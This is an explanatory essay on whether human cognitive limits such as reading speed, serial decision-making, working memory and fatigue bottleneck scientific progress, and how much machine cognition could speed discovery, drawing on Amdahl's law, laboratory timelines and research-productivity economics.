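# Human cognitive limits as a bottleneck on scientific progress, and whether machine cognition would remove it

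## How discoveries are made, and what it means for thinking to be the bottleneck

Scientific discovery means finding out something that nobody knew before, such as what a particular gene does or whether a conjecture about prime numbers is true. Much of the work is thinking. Researchers read what others have found, form hypotheses, design tests, write code, analyse data and write up results. Until recently only trained people could do these things, and trained people are scarce. AI systems now do a growing share of them, often faster than people and in as many copies as the available computers can run. Whether this speeds up discovery, and by how much, depends on how far human thinking was holding it back.

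The cognitive labour of research consists of reading, reasoning, designing, coding, analysing and writing, whether a person or a machine does it. The rest of the work is handling physical things and waiting for them. A bottleneck is the step or input that limits the pace of the whole, so speeding up the others helps little. For example, if a kitchen has six cooks and one small oven, adding a seventh cook does not get dinner ready any earlier.

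### The discovery cycle in an ordinary laboratory

Research follows a loop called the discovery cycle. Researchers choose a question, form a hypothesis, design and run a test, analyse it, check the result and pass it on to others, who start again from there. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) divides the loop into eight steps. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides biomedical research into nine tasks and classes all but one, running the experiment, as cognitive rather than physical. In practice, researchers don't go through the steps once and in order. A failed experiment may expose a flaw in the design, and an odd result may send the researcher back to the literature.

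A routine project shows where the time goes. To find out what a gene does, biologists often disable it and see what changes in the cell. *An efficient and cost-effective method for disrupting genes in RAW264.7 macrophages* (Hossain and O'Connor, 2024) gives a full protocol for doing this in a widely used line of mouse immune cells. The protocol uses CRISPR-Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA at a site specified by a short "guide" molecule. The cell often makes errors when it repairs the cut, and these can disable the gene.

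| Step | Kind of work | Time in the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a gene and predict what its loss will do | Cognitive labour | Before the protocol starts |
| Choose three guide sequences for the gene | Cognitive labour (a web tool ranks the candidates) | Not itemised |
| Insert each guide into a ring of DNA, copy it in bacteria, confirm it by sequencing | Physical work and waiting | Not itemised |
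| Drive the DNA into the mouse cells with an electric pulse | Physical work | About 20 minutes |
| Let the cells recover | Waiting | 24 hours |
| Kill the cells that took up no DNA with an antibiotic | Waiting, with fresh medium every 2–3 days | 7 days |
| Spread the survivors thinly over a plate and let separate colonies grow | Waiting | 12 days |
| Grow the chosen colonies further | Waiting | 2–3 days |
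| Extract DNA and sequence the target site | Physical work | Not itemised |
| Find the mutations in the sequence data | Cognitive labour (a program does the analysis) | Not itemised |
| Confirm that the gene's protein has gone | Physical work and waiting | Up to a day |

The protocol takes five to six weeks. The four periods in which cells simply grow take 22 or 23 days, between half and two thirds of the total. Software already does most of the thinking within the protocol, so a biologist who thought a thousand times faster would finish in about the same week. At the end, the laboratory has only the line of cells without the gene that is needed for the experiment the biologist cared about, and still has to see how those cells behave.

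The growing periods are serial work because each must end before the next step can start. A colony, for example, has to grow before anyone can pick it. Work on different genes can go on in parallel. Hossain and O'Connor tested 21 guides against seven genes, and their protocol lets a laboratory disrupt several genes at once within the same five or six weeks. Extra workers, human or machine, speed up parallel work but not a chain of serial steps.

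It also matters whether one counts the hours people work or the calendar time from the start of a project to its result. The gap between the two is extreme in peer review, in which other scientists assess a manuscript before a journal publishes it. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on a review in each round. Reviewing is entirely cognitive work, but the manuscript spends nearly all of those 17 weeks waiting for somebody to pick it up, so a reviewer who read ten times as fast would save only about five hours.

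Thinking takes up a much larger share of a whole project than of the gene protocol. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight biomedical researchers how the time was divided on a published project each had led. The projects lasted 72 months on average. Running experiments took 27 per cent of that time, getting the paper published 19 per cent, and ethics approval and permits 3 per cent. The other half went on reading, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing data, interpreting results and writing. Data analysis took 17 per cent, and coming up with the idea took 5 per cent. These figures are eight people's recollections, and a month counted as data analysis is one in which analysis was the team's main concern, including nights and weekends. Half is therefore a generous estimate of the time spent thinking, but even a much lower estimate would leave many months that a faster thinker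 could save.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic of bottlenecks comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) argued against relying on computers with many processors working in parallel to make progress. About 40 per cent of the instructions in real programs went on "housekeeping", the management of data, which seemed to be inherently sequential. Special-purpose engineering might halve that share, but the remaining 20 per cent would limit the job to five times its old speed, however many processors shared the rest. Cutting the housekeeping to a third of its original amount, which Amdahl thought highly improbable, would raise the limit to about seven times.

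The 1967 paper has no equations, but the argument fits in one line. If a share *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, the term *p*/*s* shrinks to nothing and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). It can never go higher.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent thinking and 60 running experiments. Thinking ten times faster cuts the 40 days to 4, so the project takes 64 days, a speed-up of 1.56. Instant thinking would cut it to 60 days, a speed-up of 1.67. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, and any further increase saves at most four more days.

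Hebenstreit and colleagues use a formula of the same form, dividing the time that AI can compress by a speed-up factor and adding the time that it cannot. For their eight projects, the maximum speed-up depends heavily on which tasks count as compressible. If everything except the experiments counts as thinking, *p* is 0.73 and instant thinking makes a project about 3.6 times faster. If ethics committees and journals still take as long as they do now, *p* falls to about a half and the limit to about 2.

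The law assumes that thinking and other work never happen at the same time. But researchers often plan the next test while the cells for the current one are growing, and eliminating that thinking would save no time. The limit on the speedup for a well-run laboratory is therefore lower than a calculation from its timesheets would give. The law also assumes a fixed amount of work. A laboratory with abundant thinking might instead run ten projects at once, if it had the bench space. Each would take nearly as long as before, but the laboratory would publish more in a year.

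### Thinking faster and thinking better

So far we have assumed a faster thinker that reaches the same conclusions and orders the same experiments, so the experiments still take 60 days. A better thinker would order different experiments. It might see that two of the planned tests cannot distinguish between the rival hypotheses, that someone answered the question years ago, or that one measurement could replace five.

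Suppose that better thinking halves the number of experiments in the 100-day project and that the thinking is also instant. The project now takes 30 days, a speed-up of 3.3. If the thinking were better but no faster, the project would take 70 days, with 40 of thought and 30 of experiments. Instant thinking alone would do more, cutting the project to 60 days, but it could not shorten the project further because the experiments take that long. Better thinking can, by reducing the number of experiments. The size of that reduction depends on how many of the experiments were avoidable, which can't be calculated from Amdahl's formula.

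One of the eight researchers surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues described a project in which twelve months of laboratory work had gone into optimising the wrong thing. The researcher doubted that an AI with human intellect and greater speed would have helped, and added that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than people do. Hebenstreit and colleagues left any reduction in the number of experiments out of their estimates because they found it too hard to predict. Their figures therefore cover only faster thinking and faster handling, which they acknowledge limits the gains they report.

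*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and Kuo, 2025) provides some direct evidence on the value of choosing experiments well. It reviews studies of laboratories in which machine learning picks each experiment and automated equipment carries it out. To reach a given goal, a reference strategy needed a median of six times as many experiments as machine learning did, though the ratio varied widely. The advantage tended to grow with the number of variables. If the 60 days in the example were ten experiments of six days each, a sixfold reduction would cut the time to about ten days.

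That would be a hopeful reading, because these systems mostly search for the best setting within a range that people have already laid out, such as the ingredients and temperatures for a material. Choosing what to investigate is a different skill. Using a theory to choose experiments can also backfire if the theory is wrong. In *Automating the Practice of Science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) point to simulation studies in which randomly chosen experiments were more informative than theory-guided ones.

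Avoiding an experiment does not always save time. Hossain and O'Connor's project used three guides per gene, and 17 of the 21 guides worked. A perfect predictor would have picked one good guide per gene and spared the laboratory two thirds of the cloning. But the guides can go through the protocol in parallel, so the cells would have taken just as long to grow. Better thinking shortens a project when it removes a step that later steps must wait for. If all three guides for a gene had failed, a good prediction would have saved a second round of five or six weeks.

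The two kinds of improvement overlap. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster can consider a thousand times as many possible next steps during the three weeks the cells take to grow, and may well choose a better one. How much the added speed would improve its choices is an open question, and the answer probably varies a great deal by field.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People often treat a yes to one of three questions as an answer to another: whether human thought limits science now, whether machines can supply that thought, and how much sooner discoveries would come if they did.

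Informed people disagree about what limits science today. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, holds that expert time limits every part of scientific work, because a day spent reading can't be spent testing another hypothesis. Musslick and colleagues hold that the pace of science depends mainly on the capacity to carry out research, since laboratory studies in biology and chemistry can take years. These views conflict less than they seem to, because both limits can apply in the same laboratory. A shortage of expert hours restricts how many ideas it can pursue, and the length of an experiment restricts how soon any one of them yields a result.

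We have to judge task by task whether machines can do the thinking. Musslick and colleagues name four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor or inaccessible inputs, too many possibilities to search, a need for complicated hardware, and goals that nobody can state precisely. Better reasoning may help with several of these, but it doesn't by itself provide the hardware. DeBardeleben instead assumes that machines will outdo people at nearly every scientific task that a computer can handle, and asks what would then hold science back.

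The other two answers don't determine how much sooner discoveries would come. Even if human thought were scarce everywhere and machines could supply it without limit, faster thinking alone would shorten the 100-day project only to 60 days. Conversely, a thinker who could tell which experiments to skip might cut the time in half, even in a laboratory where experiments fill nearly the whole calendar and thought looks like a minor input.

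### From Good's machine to the present debate

The hope that machine thought would transform science is about as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of machines surpassing people to a 1951 text by Alan Turing, who expected that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of the infant Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978 and expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, with medicine making "giant strides every month".

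The better-known version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he argued, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* brought the argument to a later generation.

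Good's 1962 essay goes straight from machines that think to medicine that advances monthly, without allowing for the months a patient takes to respond to a drug or the days cells take to divide. The essay's editor added a note that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

The current debate is largely about the steps that Good skipped. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote his 1965 passage and object that an intelligence explosion need not follow even if machines can do all of AI research. New ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or progress may stall for lack of something other than intelligence, such as data or computing power for experiments. DeBardeleben expects a similar shift across science as a whole,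 with evidence replacing reasoning as the bottleneck.

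## The limits of one human mind: speed, attention, memory and fatigue

Evidence can replace reasoning as the bottleneck of science only if reasoning is the bottleneck now. One argument from psychology is that reasoning limits the speed of science because people read slowly, make one hard decision at a time, keep only a few things in mind and tire over a day. The measurements of these limits are mostly sound, but their effect on science is less clear because scientists have long used paper, notation and collaboration to get round them.

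### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so ten bits can pick out one possibility among 1,024.

Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. With about 30 keys to choose from, each keystroke might seem to carry five bits (log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9). But English is predictable, and a reader who has seen "the limits of the human min" hardly needs to be told the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the real figure at about one bit per character. So:

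2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Expert typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

The general formula is *I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*). *H*(*A*) is an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will do next. *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the task and everything that had happened so far. This remaining uncertainty is noise, such as whether a key goes down for 91 or 92 milliseconds, and it is zero for a typist who makes no mistakes.

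Zheng and Meister did no new experiments. They collected results from laboratories, memory contests and video games and converted them to the same unit.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits after five minutes' study | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Reaction times with two to ten lamps | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | Position and orientation of each piece | About 7 |
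| Typing English | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | One of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Speaking | Recordings in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Half-second glimpses | 30–50 |

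Blindfold Rubik's Cube solvers spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it, which suggests that slow fingers are not what limits their speed.

The rates in the table differ by a factor of ten, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the spread depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds but only about 13 at the level of words. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at only 3 to 4 bits per second, based on a laboratory task that varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how briefly they appeared.

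The figure of a billion bits per second is even rougher. It comes from multiplying the capacity of one light-sensitive cone cell, about 270 bits per second, by the six million cones in an eye. The retina compresses this signal before it leaves the eye, and Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve's capacity at 100 million bits per second at most. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. Even by that estimate, the eye sends out a million times as much information as a person expresses in behaviour.

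### Objections to the figure

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*. In Xie and Alanwar's summary of the reply, the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The dispute is therefore mostly about balance and walking, and it does not undermine the estimate for tasks such as reading a paper or checking a proof.

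Angle, whose company Paradromics develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, makes a similar objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Angle estimates that describing a body's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even with only 14 joint groups, ten positions for each and ten updates a second. But this calculation treats each joint position as independent of the others and of the one before it. Joints move together, and an arm's current position largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later, so the actual information rate is much lower.

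Unconscious thinking is harder to dismiss, since scientists often report that ideas come to them without conscious effort. In Neith's article *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister concedes that the activities he and Zheng measured were mostly conscious. He accepts that the brain could process much more unconsciously, but knows of no case where anyone has shown that it does.

The main problem with applying the figure of 10 bits per second to science is that it measures how fast people make choices, not how much work goes into them, so nobody can convert it into a rate of discovery. A chess player with 30 legal moves makes a choice worth about five bits, whether it takes a second or half an hour. A mathematician who spends ten years establishing that a conjecture is true has, on this measure, produced one bit.

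A few bits can also convey a great deal, because a short sentence can call up a large body of knowledge that speaker and listener already share, as Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. "By induction" is twelve characters long, but to a mathematician it stands for a pattern of argument. Jiang also considers it an open question whether plans and meanings move through the mind faster than people express them.

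The figure is more useful as a limit on what scientists can take in and pass on. Xie and Alanwar cite an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that pace a 6,000-word paper takes 25 minutes, so someone who read for eight hours without a break would finish 19. Technical papers usually take longer. Even a brilliant scientist can't read every paper in a field that publishes more than 19 a day.

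### One decision at a time

The eye and ear handle thousands of signals at once, but deliberate thought seems serial. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although a player who could examine them all together would have a huge advantage.

The best evidence comes from dual-task experiments, which Pashler reviewed in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994). In a typical one, a person hears a tone and then sees a letter, and has to say whether the tone is high or low and press the key that matches the letter. The experimenter varies the gap between tone and letter from about a second down to about a twentieth of a second. The response to the letter gets slower as the gap shrinks, which would not happen if people could make both decisions at once. At the shortest gaps, each millisecond taken off the gap adds nearly a millisecond to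 the response time, as if the second decision had to wait for the first. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

Experimenters found where the queue forms by making different parts of the second task harder. A faint letter takes longer to make out, but this hardly slows the response when the gap is short, because the person can make out the letter while still dealing with the tone. When the gap is long, it does slow the response. A harder choice of key slows the response by about the same amount at every gap, because the person can't start choosing a key while still dealing with the tone.

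Practice can shrink the delay. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001), Schumacher and colleagues trained people on two simple tasks over several sessions, after which some could do both at once with almost no interference. That helps with routine tasks, but a researcher interpreting an unexpected result has not had the chance to practise that decision repeatedly.

No one knows why the brain works this way. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. They suggest that brains evolved to steer a body that can only be in one place, and that abstract thought inherited the same limit. This is a reasonable guess, but they admit it doesn't explain how the circuitry enforces the limit.

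The delay in these experiments lasts a fraction of a second, which is negligible in a six-year project. Science is limited more by the fact that one person can follow only one line of argument at a time. A laboratory can divide ten lines of argument among ten people, but the steps of a single proof mostly have to be done in order.

### About four things in mind

Working memory holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. The traditional figure for its capacity is seven items, from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that people reach seven by silently repeating the items or grouping them. In experiments that prevent both, the number falls to about four.

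One common test flashes a set of coloured squares for a fraction of a second. After a short blank, one square reappears, and the person says whether its colour has changed. Suppose the person holds *K* of the *N* squares in memory. The chance of remembering the square in question is then *K*/*N*, and otherwise the person guesses. Guessing adds the same amount to the rate of correct "changed" answers (*H*) as to the rate of false alarms (*F*), so subtracting one from the other removes it:

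*K* = *N* × (*H* − *F*)

Someone who sees eight squares, catches 65 per cent of the changes and raises a false alarm 15 per cent of the time has a *K* of 4. The formula assumes that people remember a square perfectly or not at all. Other researchers think memory is more like a fixed amount of precision spread over all the items, so a person who sees eight squares remembers all of them badly. Either way, people do much worse with eight squares than with three.

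An item in working memory can be as large as the person's knowledge allows. Chess masters recall positions by grouping pieces into familiar patterns that novices lack, and a chemist can remember a benzene ring as one thing instead of twelve atoms. Expertise therefore overcomes much of working memory's limit, but only for patterns the expert has already learned.

Being able to hold four items in mind may not be enough when all the parts of a problem have to be considered together. Halford, Baker and colleagues tested this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005) by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. People were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. The graphs were in front of them the whole time,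 so having the data on paper did not solve the problem. Many questions in biology involve more than five interacting variables. Researchers deal with them by holding most variables constant, or by fitting a statistical model and trusting an output they can't fully picture.

### What a day of hard thinking does

After four or five hours, professional chess players typically start making mistakes they would not make when fresh. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control …*, tried to find out why. They had 40 people do computer tasks for six and a quarter hours, with a new letter appearing every 1.6 seconds. In one task, the 24 people in the hard group judged whether each letter matched the one three places back, while the 16 in the easy group compared it with the one just before. In another, the letter's colour determined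 which of two rules to apply, and the colour changed 12 times in 24 letters for the hard group but once for the easy group.

Both groups stayed above 80 per cent correct all day, and the slight decline in accuracy was no steeper in the hard group. Both also reported growing tired to about the same degree. The groups differed in a series of choices between a small, easy reward and a larger one, worth €50, that required effort or a wait. Only the hard group increasingly took the easy option as the day went on. Its choices between safe and risky rewards didn't shift, so it had not simply become more careless.

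Wiehler and colleagues also used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which measures chemicals in living tissue. By the last session, the hard group had more glutamate, a chemical neurons use to signal each other, in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in controlling thought. The visual cortex showed no such difference. They proposed that hard thinking causes glutamate to build up outside the cells, where it can be toxic, and that the brain limits the build-up by making further effort less appealing.

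The behavioural result is more convincing than the explanation. The groups' glutamate levels differed because levels fell in the easy group, not because they rose in the hard one, and nobody was scanned before starting work. Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, calculates that the difference, about 10 to 11 per cent, is far too large to be glutamate outside the cells. That much glutamate there would be roughly a hundred times the concentration that kills neurons within minutes. He suggests that the easy task may have become routine, but still considers it plausible that hard thinking uses up some other resource.

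Rival theories treat fatigue as a change in motivation. In the opportunity-cost model, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes, people unconsciously weigh the task against other things they could be doing, and their performance drops as the alternatives come to look better. Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that higher pay tends to improve the performance of exhausted people, which fits this model. The model fits less well with *Neural fatigue by passive induction*, a preregistered brain-scanning study which concluded that particular brain networks tire from overuse even when the use is passive. Both explanations could be true if biological wear makes effort harder and motivation affects whether people still make it.

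The participants in these experiments were not doing research, so applying the results to scientists takes some guesswork. If the results do carry over, tired scientists can still do well-defined tasks that matter, but are more likely to skip an extra control experiment or accept the first plausible explanation, and records of their working hours would not show this.

### Whether breaks help

Time away from a problem can be useful. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that an important idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he was not thinking about mathematics. Such stories are weak evidence, because people rarely record the breaks that produced no ideas.

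Psychologists test the idea, which they call incubation, by comparing people who take a break from a problem with people who work straight through. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, pooled 117 studies and found a modest average benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations. Breaks helped more on tasks that called for many ideas than on puzzles with a single answer, and demanding work during the break reduced the benefit.

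The evidence on whether sleep helps people solve problems is mixed. In *Sleep Inspires Insight* (2004), Wagner, Gais and colleagues gave people number problems with a hidden shortcut. More than twice as many found the shortcut after a night's sleep as after the same amount of time awake. But Gais was also on the team that found no such benefit in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* (2018).

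It is also unclear why breaks help. The mind may go on working unconsciously, or people may forget the wrong approach they were stuck on. If forgetting is the reason, a thinker who could drop a bad idea at will would not need breaks. Most of these experiments use puzzles that take minutes, so they are weak evidence about problems that take months.

### From slow minds to slow science

Scientists rarely work without mental aids. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone can do it on paper, because they can write down the intermediate results. Number words also aid memory. Xie and Alanwar describe research on the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words. The Pirahã can match large sets of objects one to one without error, but fail when they have to remember the quantity.

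The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that good mathematical notation works "by relieving the brain of all unnecessary work". Xie and Alanwar cite a measurement of this from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written for the proof checker Lean. Definitions grow exponentially longer as they build on earlier ones if everything is written out in full, but stay about the same length if they refer to the earlier definitions by name. This lets a mathematician use an idea that would fill a book if spelled out.

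The aids also have drawbacks. A research paper condenses months of work into a short account that a busy reader can follow, but it leaves out most of the failed experiments, which another laboratory may then repeat. Xie and Alanwar report a test that replaced papers with packages of runnable code, raw evidence and a record of what had been tried. Accuracy on questions about the research rose from 72.4 to 93.7 per cent, and success at reproducing results from 57.4 to 64.4 per cent. These packages are meant for AI agents, and a person with 25 minutes to read would probably still prefer the paper.

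Slow minds therefore slow down some kinds of scientific work but not others. Storing results and calculating with them no longer depend much on anyone's memory, and a laboratory can divide its reading among ten people. Noticing that a result in one paper explains an anomaly in another is much harder to divide. Somebody has to know about both, and if two people know one each, they have to find the connection by talking, which conveys 39 bits per second or less.

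## The limits of human science as a whole: training, specialisation and falling research productivity

Each generation of scientists leaves behind more knowledge than it inherited, but children are still born knowing none of it, and they don't learn to read any faster than their grandparents did. Newcomers must therefore learn more before they can discover anything new, a problem the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. This is one of three common explanations for why research seems to yield less progress per researcher than it used to. The others are that earlier scientists already made the easy discoveries, and that bad incentives and institutions waste researchers' effort. What machine thinkers could add depends heavily on which explanation is right.

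### More to learn, and narrower experts

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) starts from the premise that knowledge, unlike a factory or other kinds of wealth, can't be signed over to someone else and has to be learned again. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research. They can also learn a smaller part of the field, but then they need other people's help to carry out their ideas.

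Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and according to a history that Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who did.

If the argument is right, inventors should be making their first invention later in life, specialising more and depending more on teams. Jones looked for these trends in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 categories of technology. The age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, Jones took inventors who worked alone and checked whether their next patent fell into a different one of 414 technology classes. Slightly more than half did, but the share fell by about three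 percentage points per decade. Over a longer period, the age at which Nobel prizewinners did their prizewinning work also rose, by nearly six years per century.

The evidence on age is the weakest. The patent office doesn't record birth dates, so Jones looked them up on a public website that required a postcode. Patents give postcodes only for inventors who had not yet assigned their rights to an employer or anyone else. The trend is based on 6,541 people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, and it shows a rise of only one year over 15 years. The evidence on teams is much stronger, but teams can also grow because travel and communication get cheaper. The combination of findings makes Jones's case persuasive. If people studied for longer while the frontier of knowledge stayed where it was, they should know more and find it easier to change fields, but they change fields less.

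Jones compared technologies by estimating how much knowledge lay behind each patent, counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors were less likely to change fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. But inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about 29, although one might expect a pharmacologist to need more training than a toy designer.

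Jones explains this by people's choice of career. If one field demanded many more years of study for the same income, people would avoid it until scarcity made it pay better. In his model, this sorting continues until people in every field invest the same amount in education, and those in deeper fields each cover a smaller share of their field. Someone who covers a share *b* of a field with depth *D* has to learn *b* × *D*, so if the field is twice as deep, the same amount of learning covers half the share. An invention that needs the whole field's knowledge then takes a team of four instead of two. The finding may be less striking than it looks, since Jones counted only people who first patented between 23 and 33, which pulls the averages together. He reports similar results for other age ranges, though.

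The model also has a consequence for economic growth. In simplified notation, productivity grows at the rate

*g* = *n* × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *k* + *B*)

Here *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers and *c* is the extent to which they duplicate one another's work. *k* is positive if existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find, and negative if the easy ones are running out. *B* is the drag from narrowing expertise. Suppose that *n* is 1 per cent a year and nobody duplicates anyone else's work. With *k* at 0.5 and *B* at zero, productivity grows by 2 per cent a year. Raising *B* to 0.5 cuts that to 1 per cent, but so does lowering *k* to zero while *B* stays at zero. Growth figures alone therefore can't show whether minds are overloaded or ideas are running out.

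The burden need not rise forever. Jones notes that a scientific revolution could replace many facts with a simpler theory that students can learn faster. Better teaching would also help, though he suspects that the human body limits how fast anyone can learn.

### The falling return on research

The best-known measurements of the slowdown are in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2020. (This Jones is Charles, another economist.) They define research productivity as

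research productivity = growth rate of the thing being improved / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average earnings of men with a degree. Money spent on a microscope therefore counts as the number of people whose salaries it could have paid.

Computer chips are the simplest example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

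| Case | Measure of progress | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | Growth in productivity | 23 | 41 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18 | 18 |
| Maize, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23 | 52 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23 | 19 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 6 | 12 |
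| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 11 | 4 |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number approved in the US | 9 | 5 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24 | 25 |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 16 | 23 |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14 | 5 |

Research productivity across the economy fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Most of this fall comes from the rise in research effort, because growth slowed by less than a factor of two.

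How far productivity fell depends on what one counts as effort. The crop figures in the table count only research on the seeds themselves. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection shrinks the fall for maize from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton then rises. For the diseases, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by the number of published clinical trials. If one counts all publications instead, research productivity for cancer as a whole hardly fell. The chip figure ranges from 8 to 26, depending on how one treats companies that also make other products.

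For Intel alone the fall is 347-fold, which led the blog Nintil to ask whether some companies have simply become worse at research. Intel is a poor test of that because it accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so the figure mostly reflects a start-up growing into a large company.

The definition of progress matters even more. Progress in chips is measured as percentage growth, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts as much as going from a billion to two billion. By simple arithmetic, a unit of research effort in 2014 added more than a hundred thousand times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971, yet by this measure it was 18 times less productive. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But research productivity also fell in the medical cases,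 where this objection doesn't apply because progress is measured in drugs approved and years of life saved.

Falling productivity in established fields does not by itself show an overall decline, because research can move on to new products when old ones reach their limits, as engineers moved from steam to electricity. But the figure for the whole economy, which includes new products, falls further than most of the others. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this work and related evidence, also describes varied fields in which each further improvement takes more research effort.

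### More patents per dollar

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the interpretation. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, which assumes that a given number of ideas always produces the same amount of growth. Fort and colleagues matched US patents to census records of all private companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. They then measured separately how many patents research spending produced and how much growth went with those patents.

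Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. The response to extra spending also grew, and a company that raised its research budget by 10 per cent could expect about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by 2016. The link between a company's patents and its growth did not weaken, but the growth that patents did not account for declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, and note that regulation and market structure also affect growth.

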